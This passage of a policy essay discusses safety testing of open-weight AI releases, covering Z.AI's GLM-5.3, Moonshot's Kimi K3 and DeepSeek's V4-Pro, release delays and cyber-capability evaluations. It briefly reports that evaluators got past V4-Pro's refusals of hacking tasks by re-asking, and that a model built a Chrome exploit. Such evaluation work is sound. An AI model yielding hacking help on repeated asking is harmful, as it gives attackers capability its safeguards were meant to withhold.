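The example is incomplete by the framework's own standards. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests after malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and Z.AI's model card reports none. They also recommend retesting a model whenever the developer changes its post-training. GLM-5.3 supports that rule, because its abilities grew so much without any change to the base model. The example would be more convincing if someone other than the developer had checked it, although developers often help write their industry's standards and know things that outsiders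 don't.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

The British and American test of Kimi K3 took place during a similar gap, of at most 11 days, between Moonshot's launch of the model and its release of the weights. For GLM-5.3, CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out. A delay can therefore help outsiders even if the developer doesn't present it as a safety measure, provided they get access in time and publish what they find.

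Moonshot published K3 with weak safeguards despite the test. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, though much worse than the best closed models. Moonshot therefore had a stronger case than Z.AI for publishing promptly.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro gives even less sign that the practice has spread. AISI's account of its tests mentions no safety delay, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because AISI was measuring the model's ability, not describing its release. The model sometimes refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

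Z.AI also set different terms for its own models. It released GLM-5.3-Flash under the ordinary MIT licence on 27 August, a day before the larger model. A large hosting company can offer Flash without any security review, even though Flash was the version that built the $20.40 Chrome exploit.
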